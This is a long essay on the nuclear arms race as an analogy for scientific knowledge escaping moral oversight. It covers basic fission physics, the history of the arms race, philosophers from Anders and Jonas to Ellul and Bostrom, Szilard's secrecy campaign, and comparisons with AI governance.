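# The Nuclear Arms Race as an Analogy for Scientific Knowledge Escaping Moral Oversight

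## What does it mean to say that nuclear science escaped moral oversight?

The nuclear arms race was the Cold War build-up of nuclear weapons by the United States and the Soviet Union, in which each side's weapons gave the other a reason to build more. Britain, France, China and later a few other states built smaller arsenals. Since 1945, historians and moral philosophers have treated this history as the standard example of science producing a power that neither the scientists nor their governments could keep within moral limits. Much of the current interest comes from the debate over artificial intelligence (AI). In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, was a precedent for regulating AI. The historian Röhrlich recounts this testimony in *Can nuclear history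 serve as a laboratory* and notes that others speak of AI's "Oppenheimer moment", after the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first bombs.

### Fission and its two uses

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus into two lighter ones, usually after a neutron, an uncharged particle, has struck it. Splitting one atom of uranium-235 releases about 100 million times the energy of burning one atom of carbon, because the forces inside the nucleus are far stronger than those holding the outer electrons, which are all that burning rearranges.

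Each fission also releases one or more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. Whether this chain reaction dies out or grows depends on k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes. If k is below 1, the reaction fades. If k is exactly 1, it runs steadily, which is how a reactor makes heat. If k is above 1, it grows geometrically, and one fission leads to kⁿ fissions in the nth generation. With k equal to 2, the eightieth generation alone has about 10²⁴ fissions, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, eighty generations take less than a millionth of a second.

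Very few substances can maintain a chain reaction. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (March 1946), an early plan prepared for the US State Department to place atomic energy under an international authority, explained that uranium is the only natural one. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain the reaction. Enrichment raises that share to between 3.5 and 5 percent for a typical power reactor and to 90 percent or more for a typical weapon. Plutonium-239, the other material used in weapons, forms when neutrons strike uranium inside a reactor, and a chemical plant can then separate it from the spent fuel. The Hiroshima bomb used enriched uranium and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without such fissile materials, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) identifies their scarcity as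 the main constraint on anyone who wants to build one.

Reactors and bombs therefore share materials and technology. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can be reconfigured to make weapons material, and every uranium-fuelled reactor produces some plutonium. The 1946 consultants called the peaceful and military development of atomic energy "interchangeable and interdependent" over much of their course. Technology that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends is now called dual-use. Röhrlich disputes the idea that physics provides a clear line between the two, such as a percentage of enrichment. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centred on disagreement about where the line lay, and when states settled the question, they did so by negotiation.

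### From the laboratory to 12,187 warheads

- December 1938: the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, find that uranium has split. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explain how.
- March 1940: Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees in Britain, calculate that a bomb might need little enough uranium for an aircraft to carry it.
- December 1942: Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction.
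- July and August 1945: the United States tests a bomb in New Mexico, then destroys Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.
- August 1949: the Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.
- November 1952: the United States tests the first hydrogen bomb, several hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union follows within a few years.
- October 1964: China becomes the fifth state to test a nuclear weapon.
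- 1986: the world's stock of warheads peaks at about 70,300.
- January 2026: nine states hold about 12,200.

The hydrogen bomb shows how quickly nuclear technology changed. It draws much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants doubted that anyone would reproduce the sun's conditions on earth in the foreseeable future, and thought it might never happen. Six years later American engineers set off fusion on a Pacific atoll. The forecast was not strictly wrong, because it concerned sustained reactions and this one lasted only an instant, but it would have been a poor guide for anyone planning controls.

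The warhead totals are estimates, since most nuclear-armed governments publish almost nothing. The peak figure comes from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) gives a total of 12,187 warheads for January 2026, with about 9,745 in military stockpiles and the rest retired and awaiting dismantlement. The total has fallen by more than four-fifths since 1986, though the military stockpiles were about 130 warheads larger than in the previous year's estimate.

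### Who was supposed to do the overseeing

Moral oversight means the power of scientists, citizens, governments or international bodies to restrain a technology on moral grounds. This covers three different arrangements, and people who say that nuclear science escaped oversight do not always say which one they mean.

One form of moral oversight is scientists' own restraint. They can refuse a line of work, withhold a result or warn the public about it. Before the war, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret, with mixed success at best.

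Another form of oversight is control by a state and its public, through laws, budgets, elections and the military chain of command. The US government firmly controlled the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, but the public had almost no control over it. Voters did not know it existed, and only a handful of members of Congress knew what they were funding. Such secrecy may keep a weapon from an enemy, but it also prevents citizens from judging it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites work by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe arguing that secrecy can also badly damage deliberation inside government and weaken the trust that cooperation between states requires.

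The last is control among states through treaties, inspections, or handing the dangerous work to an international authority, as the plans of 1946 proposed.

"Escaped" seems an awkward word for the bomb, because governments guarded it more closely than almost anything else they owned. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki under orders. A person who thinks the bombings were justified could say that oversight worked, while a person who thinks they were crimes will say that it failed, even though nobody in the chain of command disobeyed. The claim that nuclear science escaped moral oversight is therefore partly a moral judgement about what governments chose to do, and evidence about who held the weapons cannot settle it alone. The claim is easiest to defend for control among states, because each government could restrain itself but none could be sure that its rivals would do the same.

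### Giants, infants and missiles

The best-known statement of the idea comes from General Omar Bradley, then chief of staff of the US Army. Speaking to the Boston Chamber of Commerce on 10 November 1948, the eve of Armistice Day, Bradley (1948) said in *Armistice Day Address*, "Our knowledge of science has clearly outstripped our capacity to control it." A few sentences later he added, "Ours is a world of nuclear giants and ethical infants." When The Spectator (1948) printed the passage in London three weeks afterwards, that line was unchanged, but Bradley's "many men of science" had become "too many". The magazine's columnist remarked that people had said something like this before, perhaps rather often, though not always with a general's authority, and asked where the way out was.

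Bradley spent most of the speech arguing for patient negotiation backed by rearmament, which does not sound much like the famous lines. He defended the enlargement of American forces and blamed the Soviet Union for the tension. He argued that the United States had offered to submit the secret of the bomb to the United Nations, and that the offer failed because it came with a demand for worldwide inspection. The speech therefore explains the situation in two ways, saying both that mankind is morally immature and that the Soviet Union refused a specific bargain. These explanations call for different remedies, but the famous quotation includes only the first.

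Martin Luther King Jr. gave the idea its other familiar form in *The World House*, a chapter of his last book, where he warned that people whose science grows faster than their morality "end up with guided missiles and misguided men" (King, 1967). He had already written "We have guided missiles and misguided men" in *Strength to Love* (King, 1963), in a sermon on the biblical parable of the rich fool. The line may be older still, since he had published the same sermon in a magazine two years earlier as *The Man Who Was a Fool* (King, 1961).

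In his Nobel Peace Prize lecture, *The quest for peace and justice*, King (1964) described a moral and spiritual "lag" behind technology. He traced racial injustice, poverty and war to mankind's "ethical infantilism", a phrase close to Bradley's. He saw nuclear arms as a symptom of this wider problem and moral growth as the remedy, and he expressly denied wanting to turn back the clock of scientific progress. Neither he nor Bradley thought the lag was permanent, so their position is milder than the argument people now build on their words.

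### The argument, step by step

That argument ends with AI and uses some terms that need defining. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Developers train a model by having computers adjust an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. These weights make up the finished model, and anyone who has them can copy them like any other file. If a developer lets anyone download the weights, the model is called open-weight. Compute is the computing power, supplied by specialised chips, needed to train and run a model.

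Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can unlearn the knowledge. Once people know that a thing is possible and roughly how to do it, no law or change of heart removes that knowledge from the world.
2. Nobody can confine it. Others will get there through their own research, or by copying or theft.
3. Rivalry forces its use. A state that fears a competitor will build and deploy the technology even if it would prefer that neither side had it.
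4. Moral and political institutions adapt too slowly to restrain it in time.
5. AI is like nuclear science in all these respects.

The conclusion is that people will not be able to hold advanced AI to moral limits once it exists. The following sections test each premise, the first four mainly against the nuclear record. In the third premise, "use" has to mean building nuclear weapons and making threats with them, because no state has exploded one in war since August 1945.

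Most of the nuclear premises already appear in some form in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, usually with a qualification that later versions drop. The report's consultants considered a suggestion that the world abandon atomic energy and outlaw further research. They rejected it because they believed that every attempt to bar the spirit of inquiry fails. But they conceded that the case for suppression might have been very strong if atomic energy had no use except mass destruction. The promise of electric power and medical research was part of their reason for continuing, so they were choosing to continue the research as well as claiming that it could not be stopped.

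On whether nuclear knowledge could be confined, the consultants started from a November 1945 declaration by the American, British and Canadian leaders that no single nation could keep a monopoly of the bomb. They thought this "perhaps the most controversial" of the declaration's claims, because some experts held that no other country could match the American effort. The Soviet test of 1949 proved those experts wrong. Yet eight decades after Hiroshima only nine states have nuclear weapons, so the knowledge has spread much more widely than the weapons.

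The consultants thought rivalry, too, was inevitable only as long as individual nations were free to carry on the dangerous work themselves. They hoped to end that freedom, in which case it would no longer follow that rivalry was inevitable.

The premise about slow institutions is the vaguest of the five, since it does not specify how slow is too slow. One measure is that the IAEA was founded in 1957, after the United States and the Soviet Union had both built hydrogen bombs.

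Hatz reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The similarities they cite most often include dual use, danger to whole societies and fierce competition between great powers. Most of these scholars still decline to call the competition in AI as a whole an arms race because AI, unlike a warhead, is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy.

In 1946 the consultants accepted the first two premises, and the third with its condition, but still concluded that control was possible. They reasoned that even if the knowledge was everywhere, a bomb would need uranium, which occurs in high concentrations only under special geological conditions. An authority that controlled the ore and the plants could therefore tolerate widespread understanding of the physics. Anyone who argues that nuclear science was bound to escape has to show that this control over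 materials could not last. In several of the proposals Hatz reviews, advanced chips are the AI counterpart of fissile material. The parallel is fair while a developer is training a model. It weakens once the weights exist, because a thief who copies them has the finished model and needs only enough compute to run it, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium.

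## Why did philosophers conclude that technical power had outgrown moral control?

Bradley and King both said that science had run ahead of morality, but neither said much about how this could have happened. Of the philosophers who took up the question, some blamed the limits of human imagination, others the division of the world into armed states, and others a momentum they saw in technology itself. Their proposed remedies range from a daily exercise of conscience to a camera worn around every citizen's neck.

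### Anders: making more than anyone can imagine

Günther Anders was an Austrian philosopher who campaigned against nuclear weapons. In an essay for Dissent (1956) he proposed that the old textbook premise "all men are mortal" had given way to a new one, that mankind as a whole can be exterminated. He set out why people find this so hard to take in in *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, which a Frankfurt newspaper first printed in July 1957, according to the website Aphelis. The argument has three steps:

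1. People hold back from a terrible act largely because they can picture what it will do and feel something about it.
2. Imagination and feeling have narrow limits. A person can repent of one killing and perhaps picture ten deaths, but destroying a hundred thousand people now presents no practical difficulty.
3. Restraint therefore weakens as acts grow larger. "The more boundless the deeds, the smaller the hindrance," Anders wrote.

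Fuchs, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, uses Anders's term for this mismatch, the "Promethean gap". The division of labour widens the gap. Most people assume that the bomb is the business of politicians and soldiers, who each see only their own part of the job. Anders's example was Claude Eatherly, the American pilot who gave the go-ahead signal for the bombing of Hiroshima. The two men exchanged letters from 1959 to 1961, and Anders saw Eatherly as a man who had become guilty by carrying out a routine task.

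Anders's remedy was to "widen your moral fantasy", by which he meant deliberately stretching imagination and fear until they match the danger. He also wanted people to examine their instruments as they would their own motives. A high official in the atomic field who searched his conscience would probably find nothing very wicked, so Anders wanted him to ask what principle the weapon embodies and whether he would adopt it as his own. Anders accepted that nobody can unlearn the knowledge, since the blueprints would remain even if every bomb were destroyed. He concluded that people would have to keep deciding, forever, not to use weapons they could always rebuild.

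The first step of the argument is weak, because people restrain themselves by rules and calculation as well as by imagination. A health official cannot picture fifty thousand deaths either, but can still act on the number. Unusual imagination among leaders seems an unlikely explanation for eighty-one years without another nuclear attack. Many strategists credit deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. Anders dismissed that idea because nobody, he said, has ever made an object whose only use is not to be used. This is a poor argument, because a deterrent is in use whenever an enemy takes the threat into account, and Anders himself admitted that a threat had sometimes been enough. His argument that the danger never ends is better, and on that view eighty-one years without an attack is not very long.

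### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto

Anders thought everyone equally incompetent to judge the bomb, experts included. The philosopher Bertrand Russell took nearly the opposite view and went to scientists for support. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* traces his appeal to a BBC broadcast, "Man's Peril", of 23 December 1954. The *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955) had nine other signatories, all scientists, and reported that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". Einstein died before Russell released the text in London on 9 July 1955.

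The signatories argued that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. None of the authorities they relied on called this certain, but none could rule it out. The signatories believed that a peacetime ban on the weapons would not survive the outbreak of war, because both sides would at once start making them, and a side that made them alone would win. They concluded that a world that goes on fighting major wars must expect a nuclear one, so mankind has to renounce war itself. They knew this would mean "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". They still welcomed a ban as a first step, because it would ease tension and lessen each side's fear of a surprise attack.

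Much of their alarm came from fallout, the radioactive dust that an explosion near the ground throws into the upper air. They wrote that the American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini in 1954 had shown that the damage could spread much further than anyone had supposed. They also noticed that people scarcely imagine the danger as one to themselves and their grandchildren, a point Anders would make central to his account two years later.

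Wars have continued since 1955 without ending mankind, which counts against the Russell-Einstein Manifesto's choice between ending war and ending mankind. The United States lost a war in Vietnam without using its nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan fought each other in 1999, a year after both had tested bombs. States seem able to fight limited wars while holding back their worst weapons, a possibility the manifesto left out. But its closing resolution made a narrower prediction, about "any future world war", which is untested because there has not been one.

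### Jaspers: the bomb and total rule

Karl Jaspers, a German psychiatrist turned philosopher, also called for a new way of thinking, but he did not think survival could be its only aim. In *The Future of Mankind* (published in German in 1958 and in English in 1961), he argued that humanity faced both the bomb, which could destroy all human life, and totalitarian rule, which could destroy whatever makes that life worth living.

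Jaspers held that treaties and institutions alone could not remove either danger, because people who have not changed inwardly will evade them when convenient. He distinguished the understanding that plans means to a given end from reason in a fuller sense, which includes a readiness to question one's own ends and to make sacrifices. Treaties could hold, he thought, only if many individuals came to reason in this fuller sense. Because he considered the loss of freedom an equally grave danger, he did not rule out that a free people might be right to risk nuclear war rather than submit to total rule.

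The two dangers are not alike, however, because a population can outlive a tyranny, as Germany had done thirteen years before the book appeared, but cannot outlive extinction. Those who risk extinction also impose that risk on neutral countries and people not yet born, who have no say. Jaspers's appeal to inner change also gives governments very little to do in the meantime, even if he is right that only better people would keep the peace reliably. Washington and Moscow later signed agreements on their arsenals without any obvious moral conversion beforehand.

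### Jonas: giving the bad forecast priority

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who taught in New York, tried to supply a rule for guiding decisions in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. He argued that older ethics dealt mostly with people close by, whose fate an agent could more or less foresee. Modern technology, in his view, affects the whole planet and people who do not yet exist, and people's power to act has outgrown their power to predict the consequences. Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*, summarises Jonas's new principle as a duty to act so that the effects of one's conduct are compatible with the permanence of true life on earth.

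Jonas therefore argued that when experts disagree and humanity itself is at stake, the bad forecast should count for more than the good one, since no hoped-for improvement could justify the risk. He called this a "heuristics of fear", because people often find out what they value only when they imagine losing it. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes the stricter form of his rule, that "the existence or essence of man as a whole" must never be at stake. Jonas worried less about weapons than about peaceful technology that works too well and has side effects that build up slowly.

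Bad forecasts can support opposite choices, as they did with the atomic bomb. The philosopher Nick Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that many of the Manhattan Project's scientists justified their work by the mortal danger of a Nazi bomb. For them, giving priority to the bad forecast meant building the weapon. A defender of Jonas can answer that a German victory would not have ended the human species. But Jonas wanted to protect the "essence" of man as well as his existence, and Hitler's rule could plausibly have destroyed that essence, which brings back Jaspers's problem.

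Jonas's rule applies more clearly to another episode from the same project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion might set off a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air or the sea. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the 1945 test confirmed this. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had left a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and resolving the uncertainty had required ten more years of study. Jonas's rule would forbid the test in that case. Bostrom is not sure the project's leaders would have waited, since they could not count on Hitler to wait too.

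Critics have also accused Jonas of ecological authoritarianism, because he considered whether tyranny might be necessary to halt an environmental crisis. His defenders read those passages as part of his method, which was meant to frighten people into changing before anyone has to force them.

### Does technology follow its own course?

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul doubted that people could restrain technology by thinking or feeling differently, as all these writers assumed. His 1954 book, translated ten years later as *The Technological Society*, is about what he called technique, the whole body of methods people have developed for efficiency, in administration and propaganda as much as in engineering. He argued that the more efficient method prevails because people who decline it lose to those who adopt it. Each new technique then creates problems that only further techniques can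 solve. In his account, the system grows without anyone directing it, and people make moral judgements only after decisions have been made on grounds of efficiency. As a motto for this, Ellul took the French politician Jacques Soustelle's remark about the atomic bomb, that since it was possible, it was necessary.

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, put forward a milder version in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). In his account, machines have no will of their own, but people let large technical systems drift and then adjust their aims to suit the means they already have. In a 1980 essay, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner argued that the bomb is so lethal that any society that keeps one needs a rigid, centralised chain of command, closed to outside influence. If he is right, a state can hold the weapon securely only by shutting out its own citizens, so state control and public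 control, both of which people mean by oversight, work against each other.

Sociologists of technology replied that "efficient" has no meaning until somebody has decided what a thing is for. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued this in 1984 using the history of the bicycle. Athletic young men of the 1870s prized the high-wheeled model for its speed and danger, while many women and older riders thought it a bad machine for the same reasons. Several designs competed, and the modern one prevailed only after these groups wanted roughly the same thing from a bicycle. Soustelle's remark is open to a similar objection, since Germany, Japan and Sweden have long had the industry to build a bomb and none of them has one.

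Ellul's first premise holds in a narrower form. Where two rivals compete for a single prize, the one that declines an advantage may well lose. Whether such pressure or particular decisions drove the superpowers' race is an empirical question. Bostrom points out that even if every possible technology is bound to arrive, people can still influence when, and in what order. He would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, for example, because it would make plants smaller and cheaper, removing one of the main barriers to making a bomb.

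### Collingridge's dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British science policy scholar David Collingridge, is also about timing. While a technology is young, society can change it cheaply but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that can be reversed cheaply if they turn out badly.

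The first half of the dilemma fits the bomb poorly, because scientists gave unusually good early warnings of its dangers. In the spring of 1940, before anyone had built a nuclear reactor, Frisch and Peierls warned the British government that the weapon would spread dangerous radiation and probably could not be used without killing large numbers of civilians. In June 1945, a group of Chicago scientists under James Franck predicted a nuclear arms race.

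The physicists foresaw the blast and the arms race, but they and the war planners underestimated how far the harm would reach. The designers of Castle Bravo, the 1954 test at Bikini, predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They assumed that only one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute to the reaction. The other contributed too, and the yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. War planners also largely ignored nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause.

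Entrenchment fits better, because by the mid-1950s whole laboratories, military services and alliances depended on nuclear weapons. Yet this dependence did not stop governments from later dismantling most of their warheads.

Collingridge's scheme leaves out rivals. He pictured a society that learns too late what it has done. In 1942, neither the people who understood the bomb nor the public had the power to decide about it. The few who did decide were afraid of Germany, and foreseeing every later effect might not have changed their minds.

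### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a large urn, where each ball is a possible invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. No one has drawn a black ball yet, but a ball can't be put back once it has been drawn.

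Bostrom counts nuclear weapons as a grey ball because, he writes, "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard." He imagines what might have happened if Szilard, on thinking of the chain reaction in 1933, had found that a nuclear explosion needed only a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery. Szilard tries to keep the secret, but he cannot persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. The American government bans nuclear physics, and the dismissed physicists speculate about the reason until some of them work it out. In the optimistic version, governments try to confiscate glass and batteries after the first few cities are destroyed. In the other, society breaks down until nobody can assemble a bomb any more.

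His vulnerable world hypothesis generalises the case. If technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three things define that condition:

- states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what the law forbids;
- no mechanism reliably solves problems between states when vital interests are at stake;
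- people's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. It could happen in four ways. Cheap bombs could become available to everyone, or a weapon could reward powerful states for striking first. A great many people could each do slight damage, as in a much worse version of global warming. Or a technology could have a hidden flaw, like the lithium error but with devastating results.

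Bostrom estimates that if anyone could make a bomb capable of destroying a city, using education to halve the number of people willing to do so might cut the risk to civilisation by only 5 or 10 percent. The effect is so small because nobody knows, even to within several powers of ten, how many such people it would take to wreck civilisation. Halving a number moves it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 5 percent of a range six powers wide and 10 percent of a range three powers wide. If only a few governments held the weapon, a moral change in one or two of them could matter a great deal. King, Jaspers and Anders were writing about that situation, so their remedy of moral improvement was less naive than it would be in a world where anyone could make a bomb.

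Bostrom concludes that a general defence against black balls would require states capable of extremely effective preventive policing, as well as strong global governance. He illustrates the policing with a "freedom tag", a device worn around everyone's neck that sends sound and video to computers, which alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. He estimates that monitoring everyone would cost about 140 dollars per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. He argues only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true, and he admits that he says almost nothing about the remedy's drawbacks.

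The economist Robin Hanson responded to the idea in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018). He doubts that technology is making the world more open to the easy-bomb scenario, and warns about the dangers of relying too much on governance. Ten years earlier another economist, Bryan Caplan, had argued in a volume Bostrom co-edited that a lasting worldwide totalitarian state would itself be a global catastrophe, and that world government would make one more likely. Caplan's objection seems the most serious, because such a state would want both the tag and the world authority, and a bad government that had them could be almost impossible to remove.

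The appeal to luck is also overstated. Physics made nuclear weapons possible to control, but governments still had to act. Bostrom gives part of the credit for the small number of nuclear-armed states to treaties and to efforts to stop the weapons spreading to more states or groups.

### Leo XIV: disarming AI

The most prominent recent statement on technical power and moral limits is *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a high-ranking papal teaching letter) on artificial intelligence that Pope Leo XIV signed on 15 May 2026. He explicitly compared AI to nuclear technology when he introduced the letter ten days later, in *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (Leo XIV, 2026). He recalled the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament and said that every great technical power needs "adequate moral discernment and public control". He added that AI must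 now be "disarmed" in a similar sense and that "like nuclear energy, it must be at the service of all".

Cusimano Love (2026), a political scientist who advises the Holy See's mission to the United Nations, explains the letter's reasoning in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*. Pope Leo argues that technology is never neutral, because it takes on the character of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it. A few companies now do most of this for AI, but technical power gives nobody the right to govern, so the decisions belong to a much wider public. This is close to the sociologists' answer to Ellul, since people can reshape a technology that others have shaped. The letter also rejects the belief that nuclear deterrence is indispensable to security.

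Some in Silicon Valley have replied that the Church is not competent to discuss AI, which is an objection to the speaker rather than his argument. A better objection is that "disarming" AI, as Leo defines it, would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count the warheads dismantled in nuclear disarmament, but they have no comparable way to check whether AI has been freed from a mentality of "armed" competition, economic as well as military. A company or state that gave up this mentality first would also have to trust its rivals to follow, the difficulty Russell and Einstein saw in any ban on the bomb. Leo's demands for military AI are more definite: that responsibility for its use be traceable to human decisions, that force remain under effective human control, and that states agree on a common framework to curb the race.

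## Could the knowledge have been kept from spreading?

Anders and Bostrom both assumed that nobody can remove a discovery from the world. Whether it has to spread is a separate question. In 1939, before anyone had built a reactor, a small group of physicists tried to keep nuclear knowledge from spreading. Governments later tried to do the same with guards, censors and criminal law.

### Szilard's campaign

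The Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard patented the idea of a neutron chain reaction in 1934, four years before the discovery of fission, and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. The leading British physicists suspected him of wanting money from the patent. They also thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the form he then imagined. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart quotes Szilard's forecast that action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action".

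When news of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939, nobody had yet measured whether it released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men believed they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

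Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, saying that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about other business and did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in mid-March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia group had found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the results back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to abide by the majority. At the end of the month their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to settle who had found what first, but the editors would delay printing them.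 Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

Two leading British physicists, a competing group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review* agreed to help with the plan. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. Only the French had not yet agreed.

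Joliot replied in early April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because an American news service had already reported in February that the Washington group had seen neutrons. Szilard answered that this report concerned a different, harmless effect. Joliot then cabled that he favored publishing. He believed in the international fellowship of science, and he doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees without Fermi or Bohr behind them. If the French held back and others did not, the French would lose the credit and perhaps the money for research on nuclear power. He also expected manuscripts passing among four countries to reach Germany anyway.

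On 22 April his group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission; the true figure is about 2.5. A British physicist warned his government, and three German scientists wrote to ministries in Berlin. Both countries began official research.

Weart judges that the effort came "within an inch of success". That seems generous if success means more than delay. Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that after hearing of fission, Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. Two laboratories then measured the neutrons in the same month. A pact among four countries could not have bound the Soviet Union, or Germany, where chemists had discovered fission. It might have delayed the spread of the knowledge by some months, which would have been valuable in 1939.

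Szilard had more success in 1940. He held back his own long paper on how a reactor might work and persuaded a graduate student to withhold a thesis that was already in proof. Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that a reactor would create a new fissionable element, later named plutonium, and agreed to delay publication. The American government would not act, and an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. In June two Berkeley physicists who had not seen the connection with fission published a discovery closely related to Turner's prediction. Their colleagues protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, on his own initiative, asked journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled everything Americans published on fission.

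France was falling when Breit wrote his letters. The Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence told him he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier, but now felt the country was practically at war. Breit also needed only Americans to agree, while Szilard had needed Joliot's consent. The censorship was meant to keep results from Germany, not to stop the bomb. Szilard wanted his own side to pursue uranium research, and had asked President Roosevelt to support it in 1939.

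Szilard also noticed that secrecy would do the most harm to young physicists who had not yet made a name, because they needed to publish to start their careers. He suggested a fund to compensate them.

### The graphite measurement

The most famous result that Szilard kept out of print concerned graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more nuclei. The moderator must not absorb too many neutrons itself. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that the carbon in graphite absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but a senior colleague at Columbia sided with Szilard.

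In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured neutron absorption in graphite and got a much higher figure than Fermi had. The German programme gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) present evidence that makes this much less likely. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern values and found that the German graphite did absorb nearly twice as many neutrons as the best American grade, because it contained more boron. American firms could get unusually pure raw material from Pennsylvania. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of coke of any kind. Park and his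 colleagues see the German army's decision against graphite in 1942 as a reasonable response to these shortages. They also conclude that Fermi's low figure almost certainly resulted from errors in his experiment.

A further difficulty, which Ord mentions, is that Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement for graphite in the American journal *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans appear not to have noticed. If that is right, the secret was already in print. A paper by Fermi would have been harder to miss and might have led the Germans to look for purer graphite, so withholding it may have had some value, though probably little.

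In research for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on risks from advanced AI, Katja Grace studied the whole campaign. MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her conclusions. The patent neither kept the idea secret for long nor interested the military. The later efforts kept many sensitive results out of print and probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. They may have made little difference to the actual outcome, because the German project fell far behind for other reasons. It is fair to judge Szilard by the expected effect, because he could not know in 1940 that Germany would falter.

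The campaign's most durable effect may have been on the American government. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that the physicists' system of reviewing papers passed to civilian officials and then, by 1943, to the army. The scientists who set it up to restrain themselves expected it to be temporary, but the government went on to use it to keep the project secret from its own citizens.

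### Guards, leaks and spies

The army divided the Manhattan Project's work so that most staff knew only their own part, disguised its sites and hid its budget, but information still got out. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, a Federation of American Scientists article on the project's declassified official history, reports that agents handled more than 1,500 cases of project information reaching unauthorised people, along with about 100 suspected cases of espionage and 200 of sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 several Protestant clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235, and agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

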